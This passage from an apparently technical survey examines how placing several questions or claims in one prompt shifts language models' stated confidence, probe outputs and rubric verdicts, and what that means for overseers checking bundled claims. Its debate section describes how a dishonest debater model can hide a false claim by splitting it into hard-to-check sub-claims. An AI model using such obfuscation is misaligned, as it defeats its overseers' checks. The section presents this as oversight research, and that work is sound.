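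Kim and Kang did not test prompts with several questions, but a batch changes the instructions and also shows the model the format of its earlier answers. If the first seven answers are bare years, the eighth is more likely to be "1932" than "It opened in 1932", so the token confidence of "1932" rises even if the model is no surer of the year. The experiment proposed for stated confidence would hold this effect constant, since it fixes the target's answer and the format. Even then, token confidence isn't a neutral standard for judging stated confidence, because neighbouring questions may affect both.

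### Do probes stay valid as the context grows?

If a probe's output changes when other questions are present, the model's assessment may have changed, or the model may be encoding the same assessment in a way the probe's fixed formula no longer fits. Several studies have fitted probes on short prompts and then used them in longer contexts.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how adding a passage of text to the prompt changes a model's encoding of truth. For each statement, they computed a "truth vector" by subtracting the activations for a false response from those for a true one. They then measured the angle between the vectors computed with and without the passage. In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the two vectors were almost perpendicular in early layers and much closer in direction in the middle layers, but they never fully aligned.

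If the vector keeps its length but turns by an angle θ, a probe aligned with the old direction detects only cos θ times the original separation between true and false statements. At 60° it detects half the separation, and at 90° it detects none. Beyond 90°, it labels true statements false and vice versa. A longer vector can partly make up for the loss, and added text did generally lengthen it.

Text that contradicted what the model had learned in training changed the vectors' direction more than text that agreed with it. Relevant text also generally changed their direction or length more than irrelevant text. If the same holds for batches, a probe should have more trouble when the neighbours are about the same subject as the target than when they are unrelated.

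A conversation can reverse the encoding. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a probe to Gemma 3 27B that separated factual from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with wrong answers. After that, the probe tended to score false answers to unrelated questions as more factual than the factual ones. Of these experiments, this one came closest to testing the effect of neighbouring questions, but the instruction to give opposite answers may have caused most of the reversal.

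The researchers next fitted a probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it would not just follow whichever answer the prompt called for. They replayed one conversation in which a model comes to describe itself as conscious, and another in which it makes claims about spiritual energy and calls itself a god. The probe still worked on general science questions, but it reversed again on questions about the topic of each conversation.

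The model's answers changed as well. Its accuracy fell from 86% to 36% on questions about consciousness and from 78% to zero on questions about spiritual energy, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. The probe may therefore have been following the answers that suited the model's current role. In a scripted argument between two models, the probe's output swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. The effect was much weaker after science fiction stories, and a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed little change.

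Lampinen and colleagues used only a few conversations, most of them deliberately strange, and did not find the mechanism behind the changes. Their results suggest that a batch of unrelated factual questions would disturb a probe less than a long discussion of the target question's subject. They also found that steering the model along a fixed direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

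A probe can become less useful without reversing. Tran trained one on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers and tested it on other questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer. The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones before and after the user's suggestion.

| Kind of confidence | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 |
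| Token confidence | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Probe | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 |

Stated confidence went from the worst of the four to the second best, and only P(True) stayed about the same. A researcher who chose a signal by its performance on single questions could easily have picked one that got much worse in the conversation.

Tran argues that the probe came to track whether the model was sticking with its answer rather than whether the answer was true. When the user merely asked again, the probe's output rose by an average of 0.32 on answers that stayed wrong. It rose by 0.20 for Llama-3-8B but fell for Mistral-7B and Phi-4, so the rise does not hold for every model. The user's messages were about the target question, and neighbouring questions may have a different effect.

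An experiment on batches could show whether a probe has stopped working or the model's assessment has changed. Researchers would fit one probe on questions asked alone and another on questions in batches, then test both on new batches. If only the second separates right answers from wrong ones well, the model still encodes the information, but differently. If neither does, but the first still works when the same questions are asked alone, the other questions have probably weakened the model's internal estimate.

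## What does this mean for checking many claims delivered together?

People who oversee a model often receive its work as a *bundle of claims*, such as a research report, an account of the changes it made to a program, or an argument in which each step depends on the last. The long answers tested in *VeriFastScore* (2025) contained about 23 checkable claims each. Most overseers can't check every claim, so they may check those in which the model has low confidence and accept the rest. This works well only if the model's confidence in a claim depends on the claim and not on what surrounds it.

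### Scoring every claim in one list

Many methods already score all the claims in one prompt. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced a method that removes doubtful claims from an answer. One of its prompts asks GPT-4 to split a text into small claims and write a confidence score from 0 to 1 next to each, so the earlier scores are in the model's context when it scores later claims. The researchers combined the two steps for convenience.

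Sampling five more answers to the same question and counting how many supported each claim gave better results. This method also checks the claims together, because GPT-4 compares the whole list with each new answer in one prompt.

Mohri and Hashimoto then keep only the claims that score above a cut-off, which they set using answers whose claims they had checked by hand. Suppose they have 25 such answers and want 80% of future answers to contain no false claims. They find the highest score that any false claim received in each answer and use the 21st-lowest of these 25 scores as the cut-off (26 × 0.8 = 20.8, rounded up). If a new answer comes from the same source, there is at least an 80% chance that every claim above the cut-off is true. With the sampling method, the share of GPT-4's biographies with no false claims rose from about 25% to about 80%, and about half of the claims remained.

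This guarantee can hold despite context effects. If the neighbours raise every score by 3 points, both in the answers used to set the cut-off and in later ones, the cut-off also rises by 3 points and the same claims stay. If they raise scores more in some answers than in others, the cut-off has to be high enough for the inflated answers, so the method removes more true claims from the rest. The guarantee can fail if later bundles differ systematically from those used to set the cut-off, for example by being three times as long. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that a large change in the inputs could invalidate it.

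Newer methods still put all the claims in a single list. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) gives a model the numbered claims from a student's solution to a mathematics problem and asks for an "independent" confidence score for each. But the other claims are still in the context when the model scores each one, so the instruction may not make the scores independent.

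Other methods have the model score its claims as it writes them. *LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to give a confidence score with each sentence of a long answer. *Think Through Uncertainty* trains a model to score each small claim, then filters out the doubtful ones.

Even without such training, stated confidence can help find false claims. In a small test in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, DeepSeek Flash wrote five claims about each of 20 people and gave a confidence for each claim. Wikipedia supported 83 claims and contradicted five. Mean confidence was 0.92 for the supported claims and 0.83 for the contradicted ones. One contradicted claim had a confidence of at least 0.90, so an overseer who checked only claims below that level would have missed it. Five false claims are too few for a reliable estimate, and the test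 did not compare these scores with scores for the same claims alone.

### Scoring claims one at a time

The alternative is to show the model one claim per prompt. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) tested this on biographies and two other sets of long answers. In one version, the model saw only the claim, and its confidence was P(True). Another version added the passage the claim came from, or the prompt that produced the passage. The table shows averages over the three question sets for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

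| Measure of confidence in the claim | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| P(True), claim only | 22.8% | 0.745 |
| P(True), claim with its source | 19.8% | 0.777 |
| Stated score from 0 to 10 | 18.1% | 0.684 |
| Share of newly sampled answers that support the claim | 10.1% | 0.815 |

Showing the source lowered ECE in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set and never lowered AUROC, so removing all the surrounding text tends to worsen calibration. But the source may help simply by showing which person a claim is about, rather than through the other claims in it. For example, when Mohri and Hashimoto asked GPT-4 about John Estes, it listed four people with that name.

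Sampling new answers worked best on average. Each new answer puts the claim in somewhat different text, so the score may depend less on any one context. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) also found that comparing claims with whole responses generally detected false ones best. The scores ranked claims well but were poorly calibrated, so an overseer could use them to decide what to check first but not to estimate how many claims are false. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) describes another approach, which turns each claim into five questions and averages the model's uncertainty over them.

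Sampling can't catch an error that the model makes every time. In the trivia test in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, DeepSeek Flash repeated four of its nine errors in all three new answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated two of its eight. Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, points out that a single biography may contain both errors that the model always repeats, such as a common misconception, and errors that change each time, such as invented obscure dates. Chauhan therefore suggests measuring token confidence and agreement across samples separately for each claim, but has tested the idea only on short answers.

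*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* also found that the models' own assessments tended to be lower for claims from later in an answer. The models assessed the claims one at a time, so earlier scores can't have caused this. Perhaps the models started with the claims they were most confident in. So if confidence drops over the course of a list, that alone doesn't show that the earlier items lowered it.

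### What three points per claim do to the whole

Suppose a report contains 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, and errors in the claims are independent. The chance that the whole report is true is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If the model's confidence in each claim rises from 95% to 98% while its accuracy stays the same, the report appears to have a 67% chance of being entirely true, even though few readers would notice the change in a single score.

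| Claims | All true at 95% each | All true at 98% each | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98% | 1.03 |
| 5 | 77% | 90% | 1.2 |
| 20 | 36% | 67% | 1.9 |
| 50 | 8% | 36% | 4.7 |

An overseer who believes the higher scores also underestimates the number of false claims, though this error is less dramatic. They expect 0.4 among the 20, when the true average is one.

The effect is this large only because all the scores move in the same direction. If ten of the 20 scores rise by 3 points and the other ten fall by 3, the apparent chance that every claim is true is 35%, almost the same as before.

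How much the errors cancel depends on the correlation between them. If each score is off by a random amount with standard deviation s, and any two errors have correlation ρ, then the error in the mean of n scores has a standard deviation of

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With s = 4 points and 20 claims, the mean is typically off by 0.9 points if the errors are independent and by 2.9 if their correlation is 0.5. Even with an unlimited number of claims, the second figure would fall only to 2.8, because averaging removes the errors particular to each claim but not the error they share.

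Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between confidence scores stated in the same response. The closest evidence is Li and Ding's experiment with research proposals, in which all the verdicts in one response tended to be lenient or strict together. If confidence scores rise and fall together in the same way, 20 scores from one response contain much less information about a report's overall reliability than 20 independent scores would.

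Averages can also hide errors in individual scores. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* averaged the scores for all the claims in each answer and compared that average with the share of those claims that were true. For Mistral 7B on biographies, P(True) with the source in view had an ECE of 8.3% by this measure, but 24.8% for individual claims. An overseer who relied on the lower figure would trust the individual scores too much when deciding which claims to check.

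### How many claims get checked

A shared shift can also greatly change an overseer's workload. Suppose a report has 20 claims and an overseer checks every claim with a confidence below 90%. When the model scores each claim alone, its confidence is 96% for six, 94% for four, 91% for five, 88% for three and 80% for two. The table shows what happens if scoring the claims together moves every score by 3 points, assuming that the original scores are calibrated and the claims' accuracy doesn't change.

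| Shift in every score | Claims checked | Expected false claims left unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| −3 points | 10 | 0.48 |
| None | 5 | 0.93 |
| +3 points | 2 | 1.29 |

The upward shift removes three claims from the overseer's list and leaves more errors in the report, while the downward shift lets the overseer catch more errors but doubles the work. The result depends on how many scores lie near the cut-off. Since models favour round numbers, many claims may share a score next to it. Whoever puts the bundle together also chooses the context for each claim.

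An overseer could instead check the five claims in each report that the model is least confident about. A shift that affects its confidence in all the claims equally would then not change which ones the overseer checks, though an uneven shift still could. Another drawback is that the overseer would check no more claims in a careless report than in a careful one.

Part of any change in confidence near the cut-off may come from the wording of the prompt rather than from the other claims in it. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* kept the answers fixed and varied the wording of the prompt, asking one question at a time. Confidence in between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a cut-off of 0.8.

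### Judging a whole rubric at once

Experiments with rubrics come closest to testing how a model checks several claims about one subject together. A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a text, such as whether a medical reply recommends seeing a doctor. A model can judge all the criteria in one prompt or each in a separate prompt. Some researchers recommend separate prompts because human raters show a *halo effect*, in which their impression of one quality influences how they rate others.

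In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared the two approaches on nine sets of texts that people had already judged. Three fast commercial models gave about 5,000 verdicts with each approach. To measure random variation, the researchers repeated the whole-rubric prompts for about a tenth of the texts.

| Model | Verdicts that changed with the whole rubric | Verdicts that changed on a rerun | Change in accuracy with the whole rubric (points) |
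|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | +1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% | +1.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% | +0.3 |

On the texts with reruns, judging the criteria together changed verdicts more often than an identical rerun did, by 9.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 3.5 for Gemini and 10.3 for DeepSeek. About half or more of the changes could still be noise. The runs that judged the criteria together also took place eight days after the others, so an unannounced model update could have caused some of the difference.

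Accuracy changed clearly in only four of the 27 combinations of model and text set. It fell by 5.3 points for GPT-5.6 Luna on answers to questions from a web forum and by 4.5 for Gemini on assistant replies. On essays by learners of English, it rose by 5.9 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 6.1 for Gemini. In 16 combinations the difference was reliably small, and in the other seven the results were inconclusive. When the essays were excluded, overall accuracy did not change clearly for any of the three models.

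Both models had rated those essays much lower than the human raters did. When they saw the whole rubric, they became more lenient, which brought their ratings closer to the human ones. But the change did not help on every criterion. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion.

Leniency was harmful in another experiment. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two open models, Qwen2.5-3B and the larger GPT-OSS-20B, on medical and scientific answers. Judging all the criteria together lowered accuracy, measured as agreement with the majority vote of three stronger models, in seven of eight settings. Qwen more often judged that an answer met a criterion, wherever the criterion came in the rubric, but especially in the early and middle positions. It correctly identified more of the criteria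 that answers met, but fewer of those they failed. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

The judgements also became less repeatable. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same judgement five times, the five verdicts agreed with each other less often when the judge assessed the whole rubric at once than when it assessed each criterion separately, in seven of the eight settings. They then used the judges' scores to train other models. Judging criteria together produced the better model in only six of 16 comparisons. The training method relies on differences in score between eight answers to the same question, and whole-rubric judging more often gave all eight the same score.

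Neither experiment measured the language models' confidence. The results suggest that a small model is more likely than a larger one to become systematically lenient, but they don't show that a larger model's confidence is more stable.

A different judge may not catch the errors either. Rao and Callison-Burch took 84 ratings that Jev, the classifier in Xie and Alanwar's moderation test, got wrong with high confidence. The three language models gave the same wrong rating 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if the judges' errors were independent. Human raters had disagreed on most of these cases, so some of the "errors" may reflect ambiguous criteria. Still, if judges tend to be wrong on the same cases, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

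### Why related claims belong together

Checking claims separately can hide how they relate. Suppose a report says in one place that a company started the year with 40 employees and hired nobody, and in another that it dismissed 60 people that year. A checker who sees the statements separately might reasonably give each an 80% chance of being true. But they can't both be true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. Once she sees both, she should lower her confidence in at least one, which would be a justified confidence shift.

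Claims can also support each other. If a report gives sales for each month and an annual total, and the months add up to that total, a checker has some reason to trust all 13 numbers. The match is good evidence if the total came from a separate document. If the model calculated the total from the monthly figures, the match only shows that the model added them correctly.

Dependence between claims also affects how a checker should combine their probabilities. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary number i. It wrongly said that each equals i, so it gave the sum as 3i. The second power is −i, which makes the correct sum i. The error in the sum came from the error in the second power, so the two count as one mistake.

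Suppose each of the three steps has an independent 95% chance of being right, and the sum is right exactly when all three steps are. The sum and the whole solution then each have a 0.95³, or about 86%, chance of being right. A checker who multiplied all four probabilities would get 74%, because she would count the risk of an error in the steps twice.

Some methods use these relationships deliberately. In *Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024) give a model the facts in its answer that it is most confident about and ask it to improve the ones it is less sure of. In their tests, this substantially reduced false statements without any outside sources. However, a false claim that the model is confident about could lead it to change a true one.

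*EAVer* (2026) combines joint and separate checking. Earlier fact-checking systems such as FActScore and SAFE verify each claim independently, so they may search for the same information many times. EAVer groups related claims and keeps the evidence it finds for later use. It also uses confidence to decide whether to judge a claim directly or search for evidence first. If the other claims in a group raised that confidence without good reason, EAVer could accept a false claim without running the search that would have shown it was false.

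### When the joint probability matters

The probability an overseer needs depends on how she will use the claims. If she wants a list of leads to follow up separately, she needs a confidence for each. If a conclusion requires every step of an argument to hold, she needs the *joint probability* that all of them are true. If she can accept a few errors, Mohri and Hashimoto offer a version of their guarantee that requires at least a chosen share of the remaining claims to be true.

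The individual probabilities alone don't determine the joint probability. If 20 claims all come from one database that has a 95% chance of being entirely right and a 5% chance of being entirely wrong, each claim has a 95% chance of being true, and so does the whole set. If instead exactly one of the 20 claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, each still has a 95% chance of being true, but the chance that all are true is zero. The figure of 36% applies only when the errors are independent.

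| How the errors are related | Each claim true | All 20 true | Expected false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| All true or all false together | 95% | 95% | 1 |
| Independent | 95% | 36% | 1 |
| Exactly one claim false | 95% | 0% | 1 |

Asking a model for one confidence score for a whole answer doesn't reliably give the joint probability, which is the chance that every claim is true. That chance can't be higher than the chance that the least likely claim is true. But when Yuan and colleagues compared scores for whole answers with scores for individual facts in older models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, confidence in the whole answer most resembled confidence in its *most* certain fact. The models may have interpreted the question as asking whether the answer was broadly right. An overseer who wants the joint probability should ask explicitly for the chance that no claim is false, and would still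 need to test whether the reply is calibrated.

Theoretical work on AI debate addresses the case where someone knows that a bundle of claims contains an error but can't find it. In a debate, one model defends an answer, another challenges it, and a person settles only a small part of the dispute. A dishonest debater can exploit this by breaking a false claim into parts that are hard to check. For example, a fast test can show that a large number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A debater who says the number is prime can divide the possible factors into 20 ranges and claim that each one contains no factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which to challenge.

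*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different task for the opponent. One model, the prover, breaks its argument into sub-claims, and its opponent, the estimator, gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims. The prover then picks one sub-claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. If further debate shows that the prover was right, it earns a reward that increases with the size of the estimator's error.

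If exactly one of 20 sub-claims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator can find it, the estimator can give each sub-claim a 95% chance of being true and give all 20 together a 0% chance. The prover gains little from hiding the flaw, because it will usually pick a true sub-claim, for which the estimator's probability is only 5 points too low. With only the individual probabilities, the estimator couldn't distinguish this argument from one with a 95% chance of being entirely sound.

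The number of joint probabilities to state grows quickly with the number of claims. Twenty true-or-false claims have 2²⁰ possible combinations, more than a million. The proof therefore requires the prover to break each claim into a small, fixed number of parts, which can be broken down further in the debate. Overseers of a long report would have a similar problem, and might have to ask about the joint probability of a few closely related claims at a time.

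An honest prover is sure to be able to win only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the sub-claims create only limited doubt about the conclusion. If each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being false, the conclusion can have at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. An argument that needs all 20 of its sub-claims has a ρ of 20. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that a majority of the studies find this. Here ρ is only 4, because many studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority.

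We can use the same number to see how much a shared shift in confidence can matter. If the other sub-claims make a model underestimate each one's chance of being false by 3 points, the limit on the conclusion's chance of being wrong will be 12 points too low for the majority of studies and 60 for the 20-step argument. Context effects therefore pose the greatest risk to overseers when a conclusion depends on a long chain of claims. The theory doesn't establish how large those effects are in real models. It proves that a good estimator can exist, but not that a language model would be one if asked for all the probabilities in a single prompt.

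## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

The surest way to stop other items in a prompt from affecting a model's confidence is to remove them. Other remedies keep the batch and try to average out or correct its effects. A few methods group items on purpose, because comparing them can be informative.

### One item per prompt

A prompt cache cuts the cost of repeated instructions without putting several questions in one prompt. The provider stores its processing of the opening text that many prompts share, and charges less when a later prompt reuses it.

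Xie and Alanwar work out when caching makes separate prompts affordable. Suppose the shared instructions have S tokens, each item has L tokens, a batch holds k items, and a cached token costs a fraction c of the normal price. The example in the table uses S = 2,000, L = 100, k = 25 and c = 0.1.

| Arrangement | Input cost per item | Example, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One item per prompt, no cache | S + L | 2,100 |
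| One item per prompt, cached instructions | cS + L | 300 |
| Batch, no cache | S/k + L | 180 |
| Batch, cached instructions | cS/k + L | 108 |

With a cache, isolation costs (c − 1/k)S more per item than an uncached batch, or 0.06 × 2,000 = 120 tokens in the example. It always costs more than a cached batch, by c(1 − 1/k)S per item, or 192 tokens here. Isolation is cheaper than an uncached batch when c is below 1/k, which at c = 0.1 means batches of fewer than ten. For instance, an uncached batch of five costs 500 tokens per item, while isolation costs 300.

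Caching can therefore provide much of the saving from batching. In the example, batching uncached prompts cuts the input cost by 91%, and caching the single prompts without batching them cuts it by 86%.

To get this saving, all the shared text, including the request itself, has to come before the item, so Xie and Alanwar's prompts would need reordering. Anthropic, and OpenAI for models from GPT-5.6 on, charge at most a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens, but they cache the beginning of a prompt only if it is at least 512 to 4,096 tokens long, depending on the model. Instructions of only 300 tokens may therefore be too short to cache, in which case a single prompt uses 400 tokens per item, compared with 112 in a batch of 25. People who run their own models can cache text of any length almost for free.

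The formula also leaves out the tokens the model writes, which matter a great deal for reasoning models. The rough rule from the study of composed tasks implies that a question in a batch of ten gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone, so asking it alone would take about three and a half times as many reasoning tokens. On hard questions, that extra reasoning also keeps the answers accurate.

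Isolating each question keeps the other questions from affecting the model's confidence in its answer, but it doesn't make that confidence well calibrated. Isolation also hides contradictions between claims, so a checker may still need to look at related claims together.

### Masks that keep items apart

A *mask* stops a model's attention from carrying information between chosen tokens. With the right mask, a model could process 25 items in one pass while each item and its verdict attend only to the shared instructions and that item's own text. The model would process the instructions only once, and no item could influence another.

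An item's slot can still affect the answer through token numbering and labels. Models number tokens by position, so the numbering has to restart after the instructions for every item. Otherwise, the twelfth item would have higher numbers than the first. A label such as "item 12" also reveals the slot, so every item needs the same label or one unrelated to its position.

Some masks only partly separate the items. Xie and Alanwar point out that three earlier designs (for long contexts, reusable prompt modules and order-independent inputs) stop the items from attending to each other, but let the text the model writes afterwards attend to all of them. The verdict on one item could therefore still depend on the others. They recommend full masks but did not test one. Masks also require control over how the model runs, which most customers of commercial models don't have.

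### Models that read each question separately

Some small models already process each question separately. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested 21 openly released models that answer predefined questions about a text, such as whether a customer wants a refund or which team should handle a complaint. Each request contains one text and several questions, and the models return a probability for every permitted answer.

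Feng asked each model a question in its usual batch, then asked it again alone, with the batch in reverse order, among different questions, and in a batch of a different size, and compared each new answer with the original. A fifth test put the same question in one batch twice. A model passed a test if its probabilities moved by no more than 0.05. On a yes-or-no question, a change from 0.80 to 0.76 would pass and a change to 0.74 would fail.

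Nineteen models passed every test. The table shows how often the other two passed.

| Test | OpenThai-SystemOne | Bespoke-Nimble-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 83% | 88% |
| Batch in reverse order | 13% | 4% |
| Different companions | 92% | 92% |
| Another batch size | 100% | 58% |
| Same question twice | 67% | 100% |

Each model's failures result from how it processes a request. OpenThai-SystemOne puts the text and all the questions into one sequence, so an answer depends on the questions before it. Adding questions at the end doesn't change the earlier answers, but a repeated question can get a different answer because its second copy comes after the first. Bespoke-Nimble-9B answers each question in a separate prompt, but that prompt also lists all the other questions. Both copies of a repeated question therefore get the same answer, while changing the order or number of questions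 can change every answer. In the worst case, reordering moved its probabilities by more than 0.9. Random variation can't explain these changes, because the models gave identical answers when Feng repeated a request.

Isolation did not obviously reduce accuracy. The most accurate model, OneJev-4B, passed every batch test and got 89.2% of the questions right, and Bespoke-Nimble-9B got 89.1%. But the questions were about short texts and needed little reasoning. Passing the batch tests does not by itself show that a model is good, since a dummy model that gave every answer the same probability passed them all with 39.8% accuracy, the same as guessing.

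Isolated questions still share the text they are about, so someone who pastes many items into that text would lose the protection. The closed moderation model in Xie and Alanwar's study judged each comment separately but had all 16 comments in its input, and batching still changed about a tenth of its decisions. Feng did not test general-purpose chat models or confidence stated in words or numbers.

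### Voting over orders and over batches

When items must share a prompt, researchers can submit the same batch several times in different orders and take the majority verdict for each item. Xie and Alanwar did this with their five smaller models and measured how many decisions still changed when the items moved to a different random batch.

| Orders per batch | Flips that remain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
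| 1 | 100% | 1× |
| 3 | 71–76% | 3× |
| 5 | 60–69% | 5× |
| 9 | 52–60% | 9× |

Voting works so slowly partly because every reordering keeps the same items in the prompt. A mildly rude comment may look harmless among 24 vicious ones and offensive among 24 polite ones, whatever their order. Voting makes the verdict in each batch more stable but doesn't remove the difference between the two verdicts.

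The arithmetic is simple for average scores. If membership adds variance V to an item's score, and order, slot and their interaction with membership add W, the average over m orders has a variance of

V + W/m

In the voting experiment, the choice of questions in each batch accounted for about 17% of the variance between batches. Averaging over nine orders divides the other 83% by nine, which leaves about 26% of the original variance. The number of flips is roughly proportional to the square root of the variance, so about 51% of flips should remain, and about 41% would remain even after unlimited reordering. When Xie and Alanwar averaged the models' probabilities over nine orders, 49% to 60% of flips remained. A majority vote does slightly worse because a 5–4 result counts the same as a 9–0 one.

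Voting over different batches averages out the effect of which other items are in the batch, but it gives the verdict an item usually gets in a batch, which may differ from the one it gets alone. Going from one batch to a majority vote over fifteen lowered the average disagreement with single-item verdicts only from 16.0% to 12.6%.

Voting across batches reduces disagreement with the single-prompt decision if most batches already match that decision, and increases it if most don't. Suppose the model flags a comment when shown it alone. If it clears the comment in 30% of batches, a majority vote over fifteen batches clears it only 5% of the time, but if it clears the comment in 70% of batches, the vote clears it 95% of the time. Changing the cut-off so that batches produce as many "yes" decisions as single prompts lowered the average disagreement after fifteen batches only from 12.6% to 10.4%.

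In the earlier example, voting over fifteen batches would cost 2,700 input tokens per item without a cache, compared with 300 for asking about each item separately with a cache. Voting makes sense only for someone who prefers the answer the model typically gives when an item appears alongside others, which was more often right on some of the tasks.

No one seems to have tried averaging stated confidence over different orders. This should remove the part of a confidence shift that varies with the order, but not any part that all the orders share. If extra text of any kind raises a model's confidence, as it did for Qwen3-32B, the average would still be too high.

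### Balanced orders

Random orders can be unlucky. One item may come first more often than the others, or follow a strong item more often. A *Williams square* prevents this by putting every item once in each slot and once directly after each other item. For four items A to D, it looks like this:

| Batch | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
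| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Such a square exists for any even number of items. Using one adds no expense, but the number of batches must be a multiple of the number of items.

Li and Ding simulated how often a judge's average verdicts would identify the best of six proposals, using judges based on patterns they had found in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Claude's pattern, which strongly favours the first slot, balanced orders raised the success rate from 46.7% to 47.9% with six batches and from 48.1% to 51.2% with 18. Balanced orders made no detectable difference with Gemini's pattern, in which all slots are nearly alike.

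Balanced orders are only slightly better than random ones because most of the unevenness comes from the first slot, which matters less as the list grows. Random orders also lead to the best item eventually, if it is clearly better than the second best. Balanced orders are therefore most useful for choosing from a short list with few batches.

### Correcting the verdicts with a fitted model

Comparisons between *groups* of items can mislead even when the orders are perfectly balanced. Suppose the log-odds of acceptance are 1 for every proposal in group B, so the judge accepts 73% of them. In group A, half the proposals have log-odds of −1 and half have 3. The average is again 1, but the judge accepts 27% of the first half and 95% of the second, or 61% overall. Group B looks 12 points better only because its proposals are more alike. Collecting more verdicts makes the analyst more certain of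 this misleading difference.

Li and Ding propose using their acceptance formula to estimate each item's quality, then comparing the groups on those estimates. In a simulation, two groups of 15 items had the same average quality, but quality varied more in one group. Simple averages favoured the more varied group in 83% of runs with 30 batches and 98% of runs with 150. A test designed to report a false difference 5% of the time did so in 55% of the runs with 150 batches. For a test based on the fitted model, the rate stayed between 3.8% and 5.5%. Balancing the orders did not help, because the error is systematic rather than random.

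They also tried the correction on a real question, whether one of two statistical methods finds more meaningful links between technical terms than the other. An earlier human assessment had favoured one of the methods. Three commercial models judged 30 links in 160 random orders.

| Judge | Simple averages | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Agrees with the humans | Agrees with the humans |
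| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Inconclusive | Agrees with the humans |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Contradicts the humans | Inconclusive |

For GPT-5.4-mini, the fitted model also reached a given level of certainty with about half as many batches. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one application and was judged against one human assessment.

Simple averages are the right measure of which group will have more proposals accepted, and here they give 61% against 73%. The correction is for comparing average quality on the log-odds scale. It assumes that every batch contains all the items, so it doesn't account for which items end up together when a long list has to be split. It also handles only yes-or-no verdicts, so confidence scores would need a different formula.

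### Asking which answer the model trusts more

The remaining methods use other items deliberately, partly because models give so many answers the same confidence. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* cites an earlier finding that GPT-4 reported a confidence of 0.9 for half of the questions from 12 datasets. Such a model might still be able to indicate which of two answers it is more confident in.

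The method pairs each question with several others chosen at random, and the model picks the winner of each pair. A rating system like those used in chess then turns the results into scores. In one of the systems tested, a question with score s beats one with score t with probability s/(s + t), so a score of 3 should beat a score of 1 three times out of four.

The researchers measured accuracy when a model can skip the questions it is least confident about, averaged over every possible share of skipped questions. The table shows how much comparisons raised this average across 14 sets of multiple-choice questions.

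| Model | Gain over asking for a score once (points) | Gain over asking 15 times (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | −0.1 |

The method takes a lot of compute because it uses up to 15 comparisons per question. With five comparisons, it beat five repeated requests by 0.9 points for GPT-4o and 2.2 for Llama. Results were slightly worse when GPT-4o reasoned before choosing. All of these models date from 2023 and 2024.

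The scores depend on the other questions by design. The researchers rescaled them so that the question the model is least confident about gets 0 and the one it is most confident about gets 1, however accurate the model is. If three questions have ratings of 2, 3 and 4, the middle one gets 0.5. Adding a much harder question with a rating of 0 raises the middle one's score to 0.75. The method can help an overseer decide what to check first, but it doesn't measure how likely a claim is to be true. A model may also favour whichever question appears first in a pair, so it makes sense to ask about each pair in both orders.

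### Comparing an answer with its rivals

A model can also compare an answer with other answers to the same question. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, argue that just showing a model a claim can make it more confident in that claim, especially if it knows little about the subject. It might report 60% confidence that an actor was born in 1980 and also 60% confidence that he was born in 1990.

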